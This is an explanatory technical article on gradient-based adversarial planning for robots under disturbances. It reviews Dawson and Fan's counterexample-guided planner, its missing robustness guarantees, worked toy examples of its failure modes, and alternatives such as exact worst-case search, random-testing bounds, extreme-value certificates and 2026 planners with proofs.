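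The 17.7% is not an error rate for the satellite plans, because gradient search has fewer places to get stuck in the satellite problem. The satellite's disturbance has 6 dimensions and its motion is nearly linear, while the smaller grid has 20 uncertain lines and strongly nonlinear equations.

The algorithms also differ. The 2023 baselines update a population of disturbances, usually ten, whereas the 2022 planner runs one search per round and keeps every counterexample it finds. The population gives the opponent several starting points in each round, which should help it find failures. Keeping old counterexamples helps protect the plan from failing on them again. It is hard to say which would matter more on the power grid, because neither study ran the 2022 algorithm there unchanged.

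The opponent's goal also changed, from maximising the cost alone in 2022 to maximising the cost plus the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in 2023. The 2023 opponent could therefore select a likely outage over a slightly worse but rarer one. Some of the random outages may have been worse than the predicted ones for this reason, rather than because the gradient search got stuck. This probably explains only part of the gap, because the sampling method used the same adjusted score and still covered the random cases.

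Dawson and Fan were comparing a baseline with their own new method, so they had more reason to tune the new method than the old one. However, they gave all methods the same population sizes and number of simulations. They were also criticising a kind of search that they had recommended a year earlier, and the test on random cases is simple enough for others to repeat.

### More tasks, and cameras

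*RADIUM* extended the comparison to 12 simulated environments, including cars, drones and robot arms that use camera images. Dawson and colleagues again included an alternating gradient baseline, for which they cited the 2022 planner. They measured how often each method's final plan or controller failed in 1,000 random cases.

In the tasks without cameras, the gradient baseline generally had fewer failures than a black-box method that searched for failures without gradients, and the gradient version of *RADIUM* had fewer still. This supports the original idea that gradients help find damaging disturbances, even if following them greedily is not the best way to use them. In the tasks with cameras, the baseline lost its advantage over the black-box method. Dawson and colleagues suspect the gradients were poor, because a small movement can make one object suddenly hide another in the image.

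They also tested *RADIUM* on a real car at one-tenth scale, which had to overtake other cars using a depth camera:

| Controller | Failure rate in 1,000 simulated trials | Failure rate in 20 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The fivefold improvement on the real car was a drop from 5 failures to 1. With so few trials, two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much almost one time in five. Both controllers failed several times more often on the real car than in simulation, which is a more striking difference. *RADIUM* searches only for failures that its simulator can produce, and the 2022 planner has the same limitation.

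## What robustness does the method guarantee?

Dawson and Fan claim few guarantees. They state that their planner is not complete and that methods that alternate between two players are not guaranteed to converge. If plain alternation does converge, it reaches a Nash equilibrium. Their other evidence for robustness comes from experiments.

A plan is robust if the highest cost that any disturbance in the stated set can cause is below zero. Every run then has a positive margin, because the fuel penalty can only raise the cost. The cost has to use the exact margin, since smoothing can change the sign. The planner doesn't compute this highest cost. It stops when its search returns the same disturbance twice in a row, or when it runs out of rounds.

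### A local search can miss the worst disturbance

In their 2023 power-grid paper, Dawson and Fan illustrate the problem with the curve x⁴ − 0.5x³ − x². It has two valleys, at x = −0.544 and x = 0.919, and the second is about four times as deep. If a gradient search for the lowest point starts at a negative x, it ends in the shallower valley.

The planner's opponent looks for peaks, so turn the curve upside down and lower it by 0.3:

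J(χ) = −χ⁴ + 0.5χ³ + χ² − 0.3

Suppose this is the cost of some fixed plan, with no fuel penalty. At χ = −0.544 the cost is −0.17, so the plan succeeds with a margin of 0.17. At χ = 0.919 the cost is 0.22 and the plan fails. An opponent that starts its search at χ < 0 finds only the first peak. If the plan then barely changes and the next search starts on the same side, the opponent finds the same peak and the loop stops. The loop can therefore stop without having found the worst case.

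Restarting from random points helps when many starting points lead to the worst peak. If χ ranges from −1 to 1, half of them lead to this higher peak, and the chance that ten random starts all miss it is about one in a thousand. If only 1% of starting points led there, that chance would be about nine in ten.

Even a perfect search could miss a failure, because it looks for the disturbance with the highest cost, which is not always the one with the lowest margin. Suppose one disturbance leaves a margin of 0.03 and adds a fuel penalty of 0.07, for a cost of 0.04 (the penalty minus the margin). Another makes the plan fail by 0.01 and adds a penalty of 0.02, for a cost of 0.03. The opponent would pick the first, so the planner would never receive the disturbance that makes the plan fail.

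### An average can hide a known failure

Suppose there are only two plans to choose from and only two possible disturbances, both stored at the start. Fuel doesn't matter.

| | Margin under disturbance 1 | Margin under disturbance 2 | Average in round 1 | Average in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +3 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Plan B | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Only plan B is robust. In round 1, the planner chooses A, which has the higher average. The opponent finds disturbance 2, and the planner stores a second copy of it. In round 2, A still has the higher average, the opponent finds disturbance 2 again, and the loop stops. The planner returns A and a list of disturbances that includes the one that breaks A. If the loop had stored one more copy of disturbance 2 and run another round, the averages would have been 0.375 for A and 0.425 for B, and the planner would have chosen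 B.

The final pair is not an equilibrium either, because the planner would gain by switching to B under disturbance 2. The result about Nash equilibria does not apply here, because it covers only plain alternation and this planner responds to an average of past moves.

No margin in the satellite missions can exceed 0.1, which limits how much one good run can offset a bad one, but several good runs together still can. With ten stored disturbances, a plan that scores 0.1 on nine and −0.5 on the tenth averages 0.04, so it beats a plan that scores 0.03 on all ten.

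The program could easily close this gap by checking its exact margin on every stored disturbance before returning a plan. It could also minimise the worst stored cost instead of the average, which would make it choose B immediately. In *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming*, Dawson and Fan (2022) had already recognised that excellent results in some conditions can compensate for poor ones in others, so they added a penalty of 0.1 times the variance of the cost. With that penalty, the planner in the example would still choose A in round 1 but switch to B in round 2. However, the penalty is a heuristic, and it brought a distinct benefit in only one of their two case studies.

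### The best committed plan need not be an equilibrium

The opponent here sees the plan before choosing a disturbance, whereas Nash equilibria apply to games where both players move at once. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan explain how the two kinds of game differ in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019). When one player commits first, the natural goal is the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. Such a plan always exists if the cost is continuous and both sets of choices are closed and bounded. An equilibrium may not exist, even if the cost is smooth. With the cost sin(θ + χ), for example, at least one player can always gain by changing its choice slightly.

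The earlier toy game, with cost (θ − χ)², is another example. If the planner uses only one disturbance, the gradient moves it away from the best plan, θ = 0, to the right for χ = 1 and to the left for χ = −1. Storing both disturbances helps because their gradients cancel when averaged. Jin and colleagues prove that gradient methods can move away from the best committed choice even when the cost is smooth.

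If a true equilibrium exists, its plan is also a best committed plan. The plan at a local equilibrium may not be, because only small changes to the disturbance are known not to make the outcome worse. Even the best plan may not be robust, since there may be no plan that can handle every disturbance in the set.

Jin and colleagues also have a more encouraging result for smooth costs. It assumes that the opponent always gets within ε of the true worst-case cost and that the planner takes one gradient step against each disturbance the opponent finds. The planner then approaches a point where the worst-case cost is nearly flat, with an error that depends on ε. That point may be only a local optimum. More importantly, no such ε is known for a local search. Finding the best committed plan is also NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every cost function.

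### The simulator, the time steps and the stated set

Even a proven worst case would apply only to the simulator and the stated set. The satellite equations assume the target's orbit is circular, and the set does not include a faulty thruster, a sensor error or a start 14 m out along the orbit.

The simulation also records the satellite's state only every 2 s. The chaser can start at up to 1.73 m/s, a speed at which it covers 3.46 m between samples. Moving in a straight line at that speed, it could be 2 m from the target at two consecutive samples and pass within 1 m of it in between, at 17 times the speed limit. A sensible plan slows the chaser down long before this, but the samples alone cannot rule it out. Dawson and Fan define signals as straight lines between samples. With that definition, the program would detect the violation if it interpolated positions, but not if it interpolated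 distances, because every distance interpolated between two samples at 2 m is also 2 m.

Sampling can also miss a success, because at 0.1 m/s the chaser moves 0.2 m between samples, the full width of the zone it has to reach.

### What the planner offers without a proof

Dawson and Fan gave up completeness for speed because a guarantee is of little use if the planner takes too long to produce a plan. The exact planner, for example, did not finish on either satellite mission.

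A failure that the search finds is useful even without a proof, because anyone can rerun the simulator with that disturbance and confirm that the plan breaks. An engineer can then change the plan or decide that the disturbance is too unlikely to matter. The planner is therefore more reliable for showing that a plan can fail than for showing that it is robust. Dawson and Fan hoped to add completeness later by combining their loop with complete model checking and with tools such as Breach, which looks for violations of STL specifications.

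### Exact worst-case search

The most direct addition is an opponent that always finds the true worst case. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) analyses a loop very similar to Dawson and Fan's. In that loop, however, the design must satisfy its constraints for every stored disturbance, not just on average, and the loop stops only when the worst violation is below a tolerance V.

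With an exact search, this loop must end. Each rejected design violates a constraint by more than V under some disturbance, which the loop then stores. Every later design has to satisfy that constraint, so it cannot be too close to the rejected one. If moving the design by a distance d changes a constraint by at most G·d, any two designs are more than V/G apart. Only so many points can be that far apart inside a ball of radius R, so the number of rounds is at most

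(2RG/V + 1)ⁿ

where n is the number of design variables. (The paper prints RG/V without the 2, because its proof uses a ball's diameter in place of its radius.) If RG/V is 50, the bound is 10,201 rounds for two variables and about 10²⁰ for ten. In practice the loop is much faster. Mutapcic and Boyd designed an array of 40 antennas with uncertain positions, and the loop converged in 20 rounds.

The exact search is the difficult part. Mutapcic and Boyd list cases where it is feasible, such as a short list of disturbances, or a cost that is convex in the disturbance over a box of disturbances. A convex function on a box is highest at a corner, so only the corners need checking. *An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) adds constraints that are sums of products of a linear and a concave function, which it handles with branch and bound. A general robot simulator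 fits none of these forms.

The satellite problem comes surprisingly close. Its starting states form a box with six sides to vary, and so 64 corners. If the tracking controller is linear and thrust has no limit, the chaser's state at any given time depends linearly on where it started. Its distance and speed at that time are then convex functions of the starting state. "Eventually" and "at least 2 m away" break the convexity, but stricter requirements can replace them in mission 1:

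- The chaser must be within 0.1 m of the target at one fixed time.
- It must stay beyond a flat plane 2 m from the target until a second fixed time.
- It must obey the speed limit from that second time onwards.

A plan that met these requirements from all 64 corners would satisfy the specification at the sampled times from every starting state in the box. This test is stricter than necessary, so some robust plans would fail it, but it needs only 64 simulated runs.

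Mutapcic and Boyd warn that when the search is only approximate, we cannot be sure that a design is robust, and the loop may stop too early. They suggest making the final check as thorough as possible, for instance by using many more random restarts than in earlier rounds.

### Fresh random tests

Random testing needs no gradients or special structure. If a plan fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300 this is 0.049, so a plan that passes all 300 tests fails with probability at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

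| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure probability (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

These limits are the same whether the disturbance has six dimensions or a thousand. But the tests have to use new disturbances, because the planner has already adjusted the plan to the stored ones. If a failed test leads to a new plan, that plan needs new tests.

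The limit also applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. Suppose a plan fails only in the one-in-a-million corner described earlier, where six values are all near one end of their ranges. It would almost certainly pass 300 uniform random tests, but it would fail every time if a badly calibrated launcher always released the chaser in that corner. Random tests can therefore show that failures are rare under stated conditions, but not that a plan is robust against every disturbance in the set.

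### Estimating the worst case from sample maxima

Dawson and Fan published a statistical certificate in the same year as the planner. It tries to estimate the worst cost itself, including costs higher than any in the sample:

1. Draw many blocks of random disturbances, and simulate the design under each one.
2. Keep only the highest cost from each block.
3. Fit a generalised extreme value distribution to these maxima.
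4. If the fitted distribution has an upper end, use it as the estimate of the worst cost.

The distribution in step 3 gives the probability that a block's maximum is at most z:

G(z) = exp(−[1 + s(z − a)/b]^(−1/s))

Here a is the location, b the scale and s the shape. If s is negative, the distribution has an upper limit of a − b/s. For example, if a = 0.10, b = 0.02 and s = −0.2, the worst cost is 0.20. If s is zero or positive, there is no upper limit, and the method can give only a level that the maximum is unlikely to exceed. Dawson and Fan use the 97% confidence level of each parameter, so that uncertainty in the fit makes the estimate more cautious.

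Dawson and Fan tested this on a wheeled robot that navigates a narrow gap using two radio beacons, running 1,000 blocks of 1,000 simulations. The fitted distribution had a shape parameter of 0.059, so they could not conclude that the robot's position error has a limit, but they gave 0.21 m as a high-confidence bound. They also compared the distribution with observed maxima and found no sign that it was too optimistic.

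The theorem behind the certificate assumes independent draws from the true distribution and describes what happens as blocks become very large, so the result is an extrapolation when blocks are finite. If a small region of disturbances causes failures and no draw lands in it, the maxima do not reflect those failures. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that rare events require many samples. A million simulations without a failure would also support the simpler limit in the table above, which requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. The planner paper does not apply the certificate to its satellite plans.

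### Recent planners with guarantees

Some planners from 2026 do come with proofs, each covering a different part of the problem. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with random noise that acts throughout the run. Such noise has no worst case, so the goal is a high probability of success, such as 99.99%.

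Their planner first calculates how wide a tube around the noise-free path must be to contain the robot's whole path with the required probability. It then shrinks every region in the specification by that width and plans a noise-free path that satisfies the stricter specification. If the real path stays in the tube, it satisfies the original specification. A positive margin can protect a run only if the robot's drift is limited, and the tube provides that limit.

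The proof requires noise of limited intensity and a tracking controller that keeps pulling nearby paths together. A wide tube can also make the task impossible. If the robot must stop within 0.1 m of a mark and the tube has a radius of 0.12 m, shrinking the target by the tube's radius leaves nothing. In hardware tests, a four-legged robot completed its task in all 50 trials. By the table above, 50 successes alone support only an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure probability, so the 99.99% figure depends on the proof and its assumptions.

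Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, enforce requirements between the planner's time steps as well as at them. For an "always" requirement, they add a variable to the equations of motion that accumulates the square of any violation over time, so it stays at zero only if no violation occurs. Their full method also covers "eventually" and "until", and is accurate up to a small smoothing constant. An alternative version is accurate up to numerical integration error. However, their problem has no disturbance, so the result applies only to a single predicted run.

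In *Task and motion planning of dynamic systems using hyperproperties*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a counterexample loop much closer to Dawson and Fan's. They write specifications in HyperSTL, which extends STL so that it can compare several runs, using phrases such as "there is a run such that, for every other run". The loop accepts or rejects plans in the same way as Raman and colleagues' mixed-integer planner.

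Zhao and colleagues prove that every plan the loop returns satisfies its specification, provided the opponent's search is exact. If the set of possible inputs is finite, the loop also finds a plan whenever one exists. For infinite sets, they limit the number of rounds, so the loop can stop without finding a plan even when one exists. The guarantees cover only discrete time steps, and obtaining them is slow. In one test, planning took 11 rounds and about 17 minutes for a simple robot with two state variables, which had to complete its task despite disturbances and hide from an observer whether it had visited a secret region.
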